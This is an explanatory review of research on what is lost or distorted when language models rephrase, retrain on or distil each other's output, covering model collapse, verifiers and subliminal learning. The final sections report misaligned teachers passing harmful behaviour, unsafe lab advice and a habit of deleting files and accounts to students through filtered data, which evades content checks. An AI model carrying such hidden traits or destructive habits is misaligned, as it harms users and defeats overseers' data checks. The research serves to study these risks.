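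The details weren't lost at random. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one step. The story shrank to about 50 words, partly because the instruction to share the important parts encouraged each model to summarise. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises the opposite concern about an earlier telephone experiment, where the instruction to relay messages "as accurately as possible" may have made the models look more faithful than they would otherwise be. Neither experiment gives a loss rate that applies to every chain.

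The losses can also stop. Models normally choose each word with some randomness. When Mohamed and colleagues removed almost all of this randomness, accuracy dropped a little in the first two rounds of translation through French and then held steady. Geng and colleagues found that without randomness a model soon falls into a loop, which likely explains why the losses stopped. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, repeatedly changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back. A loop like this can continue forever without further loss. With ordinary randomness, between 66 and 76 percent of GPT-4o-mini's chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 rewrites.

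How much the loss matters depends on what the text is used for. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time working from its own previous version. Programs trained on the results remained about equally good at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but got steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail.

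### Drifting towards what the learner expects

The theory of iterated learning, from cognitive science, predicts what learners late in a long chain will believe. Each learner forms a belief from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Suppose a verb is either regular or irregular, and every learner starts out 80 percent sure that it is regular. Each hears one sentence from the previous learner, which indicates that learner's form correctly 90 percent of the time. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update the initial belief on this sentence, then adopts each form with the resulting probability.

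If the first speaker uses the irregular form, the next learner adopts it 63 percent of the time. The figure falls to 32 percent for the third learner and 20 percent for the tenth, almost exactly what it would have been if the first speaker had used the regular form. By then, the first speaker's choice has almost no effect, and the chain reproduces the learners' prior, which is what they assumed before they heard anything. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies this result by running such chains to find out what a model assumes.

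The prediction depends on how learners choose. If they always adopt the likelier form, in this example they adopt whichever form they hear, since an irregular sentence makes the irregular form 69 percent likely. The chain then behaves like the message about the bridge and ends up at 50 percent, not the 20 percent the prior would give. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this problem for language models, which may or may not choose this way. The amount each learner hears also matters, and *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain can preserve what it started with if the training sessions get slightly longer from one learner to the next.

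Chains of models do converge, though not always on a prior in this strict sense. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 starting texts. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and checked how much the final value depended on the original one. Convergence towards a common value was weakest when the models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued it. Testing a single step could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

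Levels of confidence also converge along a chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. Their certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. People rated the relayed versions of both a hedged and an assertive text as more credible than the originals. Readers of the relayed library story answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for readers of the original. A chain can therefore make a text seem more credible while removing details readers would need to check it.

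Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a more one-sided drift, towards certainty. They had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. The two studies partly agree, because the researchers deliberately chose many cautious sentences, which become more certain when they move towards the middle. But Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific claims that were already confident, which a pull towards the middle doesn't explain.

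Belem and colleagues found almost no relation between the models' stated views on the scientific claims and the changes the models made, so the models don't seem to strengthen claims because they believe them. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up habits from science journalism, or from training that rewards decisive answers. If so, the expectation that a chain drifts towards can be a way of writing, which asking a model what it believes won't reveal.

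A checker at each step would help only if it detected changes in meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made a single change in meaning, such as how often something happens, to passages on 80 topics and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. The models wrongly approved passages 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also changed. A short checklist of the original's claims reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points.

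### Going back to the record

Another remedy is to avoid copying from copies. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent learned.

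Each agent could learn from its own game as well as from the notes passed to it. When GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89 percent of the time. At that rate, a rule would have only a 44 percent chance of staying correct through seven handovers, yet the share of rules that the notes stated correctly rose from 30 to 50 percent. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake 60 percent of the time and corrected it only 16 percent of the time.

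Liu then let the note-writer read the full record of all the earlier games, while the next player still got only 300 characters. In the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40 percent, since it was also worse at summarising a full record. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. When a rule takes several games to work out, the early observations mean nothing to the agents who make them. Those agents leave them out of their notes, so no later agent can put them together.

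## What is lost when each generation of models trains on the last one's output?

In the telephone experiments, text passed from one call to the next while the models stayed the same. Training a new model on an old model's output can do more lasting damage, because whatever the new model fails to learn will be missing from everything it writes. This can lead to a decline that researchers call model collapse, although they define the term in several ways. Collapse can happen even if every model in the chain learns perfectly, because each model sees only a finite sample of the previous model's output, and no finite sample contains everything that model could have written.

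Suppose one in every 1,000 phrases that a model writes is a particular rare one, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of its phrases. The probability that the rare phrase is missing from all of them is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the phrase is missing from the training data and the next model reproduces the frequencies in that data exactly, neither that model nor any model trained only on its output will ever write the phrase. The phrase also has a 26 percent chance of turning up at least twice, and on average its frequency doesn't change. But its frequency can recover from a fall only if it hasn't reached zero, so the losses add up. The chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 0.53 after two rounds and 0.84 after ten. If this goes on for long enough, only one phrase survives, and the chance that it is this one is 1 in 1,000. The harder-reading rule relies on scribes' preference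 for familiar words, but sampling removes odd words without any such preference.

Besides reproducing frequencies, real language models can combine words in ways that don't appear in their training data, so a lost turn of phrase may well return. The lost name of a small village probably won't, because a model can't infer it from the rest of the data.

Numbers lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose a model describes people's heights with a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The next model gets M heights drawn from that curve and fits its own curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those M heights most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since the sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, the result is slightly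 too small on average:

E[σ²ₜ₊₁ | σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/M) σ²ₜ

With M = 100, each round keeps 99 percent of the variance on average, so 100 rounds keep an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Most chains keep less, typically about 13 percent, because a few chains in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. The average variance across chains then stays the same, but a typical chain still loses about 64 percent of its variance in 100 rounds. This happens because the variance rises or falls by a random percentage each round, and a 10 percent fall followed by a 10 percent rise leaves 99 percent of the original.

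Larger samples slow the loss, and samples that grow fast enough stop it. If M starts at 100 and doubles every round, the maximum-likelihood chain keeps about 98 percent of its variance on average, however long it runs. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves that collapse occurs in simple models of this kind unless the data grows fast enough or the old data is kept. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that the samples must grow even faster if the fitting method is biased.

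### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into 64-token blocks and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, which gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for several generations. They repeated the experiment five times.

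Each model was scored by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When none of the original data was kept after the first round, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When a random tenth of it stayed in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

The damage is easier to see in the text the models produced. Given a prompt about who designed medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage on church architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

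Over the generations, a growing share of the output was text to which the first model gave a high probability, but later models also produced some text that the first would practically never have written, such as the passage about jackrabbits. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when rare content starts to disappear, from late collapse, when the output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

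The researchers probably made the loss worse by generating text with beam search. It looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, as ordinary generation does, so it avoids rare wording even before sampling has any effect. They also tested whether repetitive text was the cause, but penalising repetition made the results worse and doubled perplexity.

### Keeping the old data

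In the harsher version of that experiment, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new pages on the web appear alongside old ones. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. The researchers either replaced the previous set with this one or added it to all the earlier data, then trained the next model from scratch.

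With replacement, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. With accumulation, they stayed as good or improved slightly. Making the text less random sped up the decline under replacement, which supports the suspicion about beam search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real data" here means only the data at the start of the chain. Later models can stay close to that data, but the experiment can't show whether they stay close to human writing.

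A simple mathematical case explains why accumulation works. In linear regression, a model estimates d unknown numbers from T examples. Suppose it then labels T new examples, with some random noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those labels. The first model's expected error is E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1). After n rounds the error is

n × E₁ with replacement

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁ with accumulation

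If each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds its full share of noise. If the data accumulates instead, the data from round i is only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the amount added by the first round, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this limit applies in other statistical models.

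| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. The third column is for a developer who trains round 10 on ten times as much data as round 1, but takes all of it from the latest model. The extra data slows the error's growth but does not stop it. With accumulation, only 1 percent of the data is original by round 100, yet the error has barely changed since round 10. So the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing without limit, provided that nobody deletes the real data.

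Accumulation worked less well when Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried it on pictures of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces continued to vary in broad features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

Even when the error stops growing, the synthetic data may not help. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies the even simpler problem of estimating an average. If only the first batch is real and each later batch comes from the latest model, averaging all the batches gives the same error factor of 1.64, compared with 1 for using the first batch alone.

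### When more data stops helping

Developers usually collect more data because they expect a better model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that even a small proportion of synthetic data can put a limit on the improvement. They also used linear regression, but mixed real examples with synthetic ones whose labels follow a slightly wrong rule. If there are many more examples than unknown numbers, the error is approximately

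σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't depend on n at all. The error levels off at p²c², and only reducing the share of synthetic data or making it more accurate can lower that floor. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that a synthetic share as small as 1 percent can lead to collapse.

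The share of synthetic data affects how much data a developer needs before the floor matters. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1. With 1 percent synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term reaches it at 10,000 examples for each unknown number. With 40 percent, the floor is 0.16, and the first term reaches it at about six examples per unknown. The 1 percent claim is correct about the limit, but a developer might never collect enough data to notice the floor.

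The experiments partly support this. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, progress slowed as the synthetic share rose, and eventually stopped. Synthetic data also slowed the improvement of a 124-million-weight language model trained on children's stories, but they did not observe the plateau they expected.

Their result doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model's error can stay below a fixed limit through any number of rounds and still not fall with more data. The two proofs also assume different kinds of error. In the accumulation proof, each round adds fresh random noise, which partly averages out, whereas the synthetic labels in the mixing proof are all wrong in the same way, so averaging doesn't help.

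In pretraining at a realistic scale, the type of synthetic text seems to matter more than whether any is present. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), mixing rephrased web pages with natural text can make a model learn considerably faster. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. This fits the idea that contact with the original is what matters, since a rephrased page still carries content from its source. But the study covers only one round of training, so it can't show what would happen if later models trained on the output of these models.

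Amin and colleagues studied the case where real data keeps arriving but nobody can tell it apart from synthetic data. In each round, a share α of the new data comes from the latest model and the rest is real. If α is at most one half, the error in estimating an average falls about as fast as with purely real data, so ten times as many rounds cut the error by roughly 90 percent. With α at 0.9, ten times as many rounds cut it by only about 37 percent.

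Learning to sort things into two categories is harder. If the previous model gets a certain kind of item wrong, a share α of the new labels for such items repeats its mistake. Once α exceeds one half, most of the labels for these items are wrong, and a learner that fits the data as well as possible can stop improving. Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods still reach the right answer for any share of synthetic data below 100 percent. Those methods ignore limits on computing time, so the proof shows that the information is still in the data but doesn't give developers a practical way to extract it.

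### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some papers never defined the term, and others changed their definition partway through.

| What counts as collapse | Example |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Stories that decay into nonsense under replacement |
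| Error rises at all, compared with training on real data | Faces that get slowly worse under accumulation |
| Error grows without limit over the rounds | Regression with replacement |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | The refitted bell curve |
| More data no longer reduces error as it used to | Regression with a fixed share of wrong synthetic labels |
| Distinct groups vanish or merge | A face generator that ends up drawing a single type of face |
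| Rare content vanishes | The phrase with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 |
| Content appears that the real data would never contain | The jackrabbits |

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. The researchers who made the graph called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

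The definitions can pick out separate problems even within one experiment. Shumailov and colleagues proved that a bell curve refitted each round with the unbiased variance shrinks to a point with probability 1, and that its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean moves a little at random in every round. With 100 samples per round, the mean is typically about one original standard deviation from its starting point after 100 rounds. It would keep moving even if the variance were prevented from shrinking.

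Schaeffer and colleagues think that synthetic data on the web is unlikely to ruin future models, because developers keep their old data, collect more of it and filter it better over time. Some of the proofs behind this view also assume that the amount of new synthetic data per round doesn't grow too quickly. They expect rare content to disappear, though they don't know how much or how soon. Schaeffer was also one of the lead researchers on the accumulation study, so he isn't neutral in this debate.

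They argue that when a model simply copies frequencies, the number of rounds until only one item survives is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. The web has about a quadrillion tokens of text, so total collapse would take trillions of models. This is reassuring about total collapse, but rare phrases can disappear much sooner. A phrase that should appear once in a sample has a 37 percent chance of being missing after a single round, whether the sample contains a thousand phrases or a quadrillion.

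### Which details disappear first

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to predict what is lost and when. They retrained image generators for six rounds on mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. By the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, so the category seemed well preserved, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. A count of bags can hide this loss because the classifier's boundary for bags is loose, and other pictures can drift across it while the real bags become less distinct.

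To forecast such losses without running hundreds of complete chains, the researchers trained models for a single round on many mixtures, recorded how much of the rare group each model kept, and combined the results to calculate the probability that the group would lose at least half of its typical members after six rounds. For nine of the ten kinds of model they tried on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted probabilities were off by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. For the tenth, they were off by 16 points because that model's behaviour changed from round to round. A short test can therefore give useful warning only if later rounds behave like the first.

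Small details can also disappear when learning is perfect and samples are unlimited. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers stop slightly before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a trace of noise that slightly blurs the output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) calculates the effect when each model trains on a share α of fresh data and takes the rest from its predecessor. The output settles into a fixed mixture of images that have been blurred once, twice, three times and so on. The average is 1/α times, so twice if half of the data is fresh and ten times if a tenth is. Repeated blurring removes fine structure well before coarse outlines.

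With no fresh data, the images turn into pure noise, whereas the bell curve for heights narrows until everyone is the same height. The two collapses go in opposite directions because different errors cause them. To counter the blurring, Khelifa and colleagues suggest stopping a little closer to the end each round. They prove that this eventually keeps the blurring from building up if there are no other errors.

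Other errors do occur, and fresh data gradually dilutes them. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) found that an error from m rounds ago has about (1 − α)²ᵐ of its original effect, where α is the fraction of fresh data, as long as the errors are small. An error from ten rounds ago keeps 12 percent of its effect with 10 percent fresh data, and about a millionth with 50 percent. But each round also adds new errors, so the chain never gets back to the real distribution unless its models learn more accurately.

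Many models on the web learn from one another, so collapse can spread between them. Wu and colleagues, who represent such networks as graphs, found a condition for collapse that depends on how data flows between the models. If model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on both A's output and human writing, both collapse. A collapses because it never receives stable data, and B collapses despite the human writing because the data it gets from A keeps getting worse. If A also received some human writing, even indirectly through another model, both could remain stable.

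In this theory, a stable source can be human writing or a model that nobody updates any more. Such a model may have many faults, but it doesn't get worse from one round to the next. The proof assumes that all models learn the same thing and that each always learns from the same sources, which is a simplification for the web. The theory implies that a developer who checks the share of human text in a training set also needs to know what the models that generated the synthetic text were trained on.

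Having more models may also help because different models lose different things. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) examines this effect for knowledge collapse, the gradual narrowing of the ideas in circulation. But if all the models descend from one teacher, they may already have lost the same things.

### Choosing what to keep

In the cases discussed so far, each model trains on its predecessor's unfiltered output. Developers often generate much more output than they need and train only on the best of it, which can make the student model better than its teacher.

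Suppose a teacher model solves a certain kind of problem on 40 percent of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 percent. A verifier that recognises the correct attempts can therefore pick out a solution to nearly every problem, even though most attempts are wrong. A student trained on these solutions may succeed on its first attempt far more often than the teacher did. In practice the gain is smaller, because a teacher tends to fail the same problems every time.

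The verifier brings in information from outside the chain, such as a known answer or the rules of logic. Using one is therefore consistent with the rule that a transmitter who sees only the previous version can't add information about the original. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that, in a simple statistical model of language, training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse. That model has no verifier, so the result doesn't apply to a developer who checks each item against something external.

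What a verifier adds depends on what it checks. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, would have caught two mistakes that cancel out, which the check on final answers in the Bangla study could not. But it can't confirm that the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so code that fails only on other inputs passes. People can judge whether an explanation is clear or a story is good, but they are slow and can miss errors in difficult material.

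*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) compared verifiers on a simple classification problem, arithmetic and text summaries. In every setting, training on synthetic data selected by a perfect verifier worked as well as training on clean data. The synthetic data already contained the correct information, mixed with errors, and the verifier only had to separate them.

Most verifiers are imperfect. Let a be the share of a teacher's solutions that are correct, s the share of correct solutions that pass the verifier, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. The share of correct solutions in the resulting training set is

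as / (as + (1 − a)f)

| Teacher's solutions that are correct | After a good verifier (passes 90% of correct, 10% of wrong) | After a weak verifier (passes 90% of correct, 60% of wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 86% |
| 40% | 86% | 50% |
| 4% | 27% | 6% |

Any verifier that passes correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones improves the data, but how much it helps depends heavily on how often the teacher is right. The last row is close to the research-level maths problems, where only about 4 percent of the attempts were right. Even after filtering by the good verifier, nearly three-quarters of the solutions in the training set would be wrong. For 90 percent to be correct, the verifier would have to pass correct solutions at 216 times the rate of wrong ones. A proof checker might reach that ratio, but a person skimming the solutions would not.

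The share of correct examples a student needs depends on the task. If a question has only two possible answers and there are plenty of examples, a student will tend to learn the more common answer, so just over half may be enough. If there are many possible answers, the student can learn the right one even when it appears in less than half of the examples, provided that the wrong answers differ from one another. This may not hold if the teacher keeps making the same mistake. A stricter verifier leaves fewer examples, and *Beyond Model Collapse* recommends considering how much data remains when choosing a verifier.

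A model costs less than a person to use as the verifier and can judge work that no test covers, but it may approve the sort of mistake it would make itself, which raises f just where the teacher is weakest. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer let such a model choose between human and synthetic examples, the model could discard the better human ones, and the next model would have less human work to learn from.

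A verifier with a consistent bias can also make the output less varied. Suppose a model writes essays that average 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 100, and a verifier slightly favours essays of around 1,050 words. It passes essays of that length every time, essays of 900 words 89 percent of the time and essays of 800 words 73 percent of the time. One round of this filtering has little effect. But suppose each new model trains on the essays that passed and exactly reproduces their distribution of lengths. After ten rounds the average is 1,025 words and the standard deviation is 71. After 100 rounds the average is 1,045 and the standard deviation is 30.

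*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses, for linear regression, what happens when a verifier filters synthetic data before the next model trains on it. Filtering removes random errors but introduces the verifier's bias, so whether the next model improves depends on the amount of synthetic data, the size of the bias and how strict the filter is. A biased verifier can therefore help for a round or two but do harm if a developer relies on it indefinitely.

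Keeping only correct answers can narrow the data in the same way. In the earlier example of easy and hard problems, hard problems made up about 30 percent of the training set after the answer check. If the next model wrote its own problems in that proportion and was no better at solving them, the share of hard problems would fall to about 15 percent and then to 7 percent, even though every solution was correct. A developer can prevent this by keeping a fixed number of solutions at each level of difficulty, but that wouldn't remove traits unrelated to correctness, such as the preference for owls.

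Selection does the most lasting damage when it limits what later models can consider. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements for each of 71 samples. With that many measurements, statisticians usually select the most relevant genes before fitting a model. Zhang and Chen replaced the real outcomes with a model's predictions, trained the next model on them, and repeated this for several generations. The genes that looked most relevant drifted away from those they would have selected using the real outcomes. The final model predicted less well even when they fitted it to the real outcomes, because some of the genes it needed had been dropped. Keeping the earlier data can prevent this if the relevant genes still rank above the others in the combined data. Once the ranking has reversed, a larger sample makes it more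 certain that the wrong genes will be selected.

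## Can harmless-looking data carry a teacher model's traits?

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a training set may be unsafe even after a developer removes every wrong answer and offensive sentence, if the model that wrote the data is closely related to the model that trains on it. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, and more than a dozen other studies that year tried to explain the effect or find its limits.

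In the owl experiment, the researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. They then asked the student, which had never seen the instruction about owls, for its favourite animal in many different ways. Because training on thousands of number lists might itself change a model's answers, they also trained a control student on lists from a teacher with no favourite. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the control student named the animal or tree in question 12 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent for the student whose teacher had the favourite.

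Students also picked up their teachers' preferences from computer code. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its number lists made students misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its step-by-step solutions to maths problems had the same effect, although the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of aligned teachers, trained in the same way, did not become misaligned.

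*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, found by an AI system that runs experiments. The system trained a model to give dangerous advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that GPT-4o judged safe, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of laboratory questions, compared with 20.3 percent before fine-tuning and 18.3 percent for a control student with an ordinary teacher. This test is less clean than the one with number lists, because safe-looking advice about chemicals could still contain hints that GPT-4o missed.

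### A theorem about imitation

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student which starts from the same weights as its teacher, and takes one small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output, moves towards the teacher whatever the input is. The proof is short in outline. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

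δ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, the student's step also brings it closer to the trait or leaves it where it was. The input affects only J, so the result holds for number lists as well as essays about owls.

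An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 1. The model's owl score is a + b, and the number it writes is 3a − b. Training on owls raises both of the teacher's weights to 1.1, so its owl score and its number each go from 2 to 2.2. A student with the original weights takes one training step to match the teacher's number, which changes its weights to a = 1.06 and b = 0.98 and raises its owl score to 2.04. A student with a different base model might write 4 − 3a + b instead. Its number also starts at 2, but matching the teacher's 2.2 changes its weights to a = 0.94 and b = 1.02, which lowers its owl score to 1.96.

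The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. Cloud and colleagues therefore tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that don't stand for anything. The teacher learned from real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned to copy only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although it had never seen a digit or a label, it recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

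The student can learn digits from the spare outputs because they depend on the same inner layers as the digit outputs, and the teacher's digit training had changed those layers. Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of each of the student's training steps with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but 78 percent of the steps pointed slightly towards better recognition. When the researchers removed that small component from every step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10 percent of digits. A very small bias, repeated over many steps, therefore accounted for the whole effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to many steps. In its experiments, the student learned only if it shared the teacher's starting weights, and it learned more when there were more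 spare outputs to copy.

### Why reading the data isn't enough

Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of finding the traits in the data, and none worked reliably. They asked language models to classify the data, showed models many examples at once to see whether they would pick up the trait, and read many of the examples themselves.

Individual items may show no sign of the trait. Suppose a teacher that prefers owls writes 347 once in every 900 numbers, and the same model without that preference writes it once in every 1,000. Either could have written any particular list. Only the frequencies differ, and an inspector can't notice the difference without knowing how often the model writes 347 when it lacks the preference. Even an inspector who noticed it would not know that the extra 347s were connected to owls, because that connection exists only in the model's weights.

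Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of a teacher's preference can be passed on through number frequencies alone. They took number lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random one, weighted by how often the biased teacher wrote that number first in a list. Small Pythia models trained on these lists acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference they acquired from the teacher's real lists, while OLMo models acquired 5 to 36 percent. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers among the replies removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order or context of the numbers matters more in some models.

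In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested filters on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their teacher tended to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher wrote plans for safe tasks such as generating reports, and the researchers discarded every plan that matched any of 25 patterns, including "remove", "wipe" and "clean". A second model then checked the 1,200 remaining plans and rejected one. When tested on their first action, students trained with this extra check chose a destructive action 42 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for students trained without it and 1 percent for the original model.

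The filter may even have made things worse. It removed between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so some kinds of task nearly vanished from the training data. Each remaining plan was harmless, but the selection of missing tasks reflected the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues don't know whether students learned from these gaps. In larger models, the filter kept most of the plans, and the students still picked up the habit.

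A filter can also fail because it misses signs of a trait that are present in the text. For example, in a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher that favours the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and students trained on its answers acquire the preference even after a filter has removed every answer that seems to show it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and models could often identify. Checking the content more carefully would help in this case, but it wouldn't help with the number lists.

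### Three explanations

One explanation is that a few tokens in the data carry most of the signal. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same next token at most positions in a list, but different ones at a few. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, describe how Simon Schrodi and colleagues identified these few positions, called divergence tokens. When Schrodi's group left the divergence tokens out of training, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that preferences still passed when training used only numbers with no link to the preference, which counted against an earlier idea that preferences pass through links between words like "owl" and particular numbers such as 087.

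*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains what changes inside the student. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a topic or mood. Blank and colleagues measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changed the teacher's activations, and used the average change as a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it was writing, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it from a model that had the vector added but was given no instruction.

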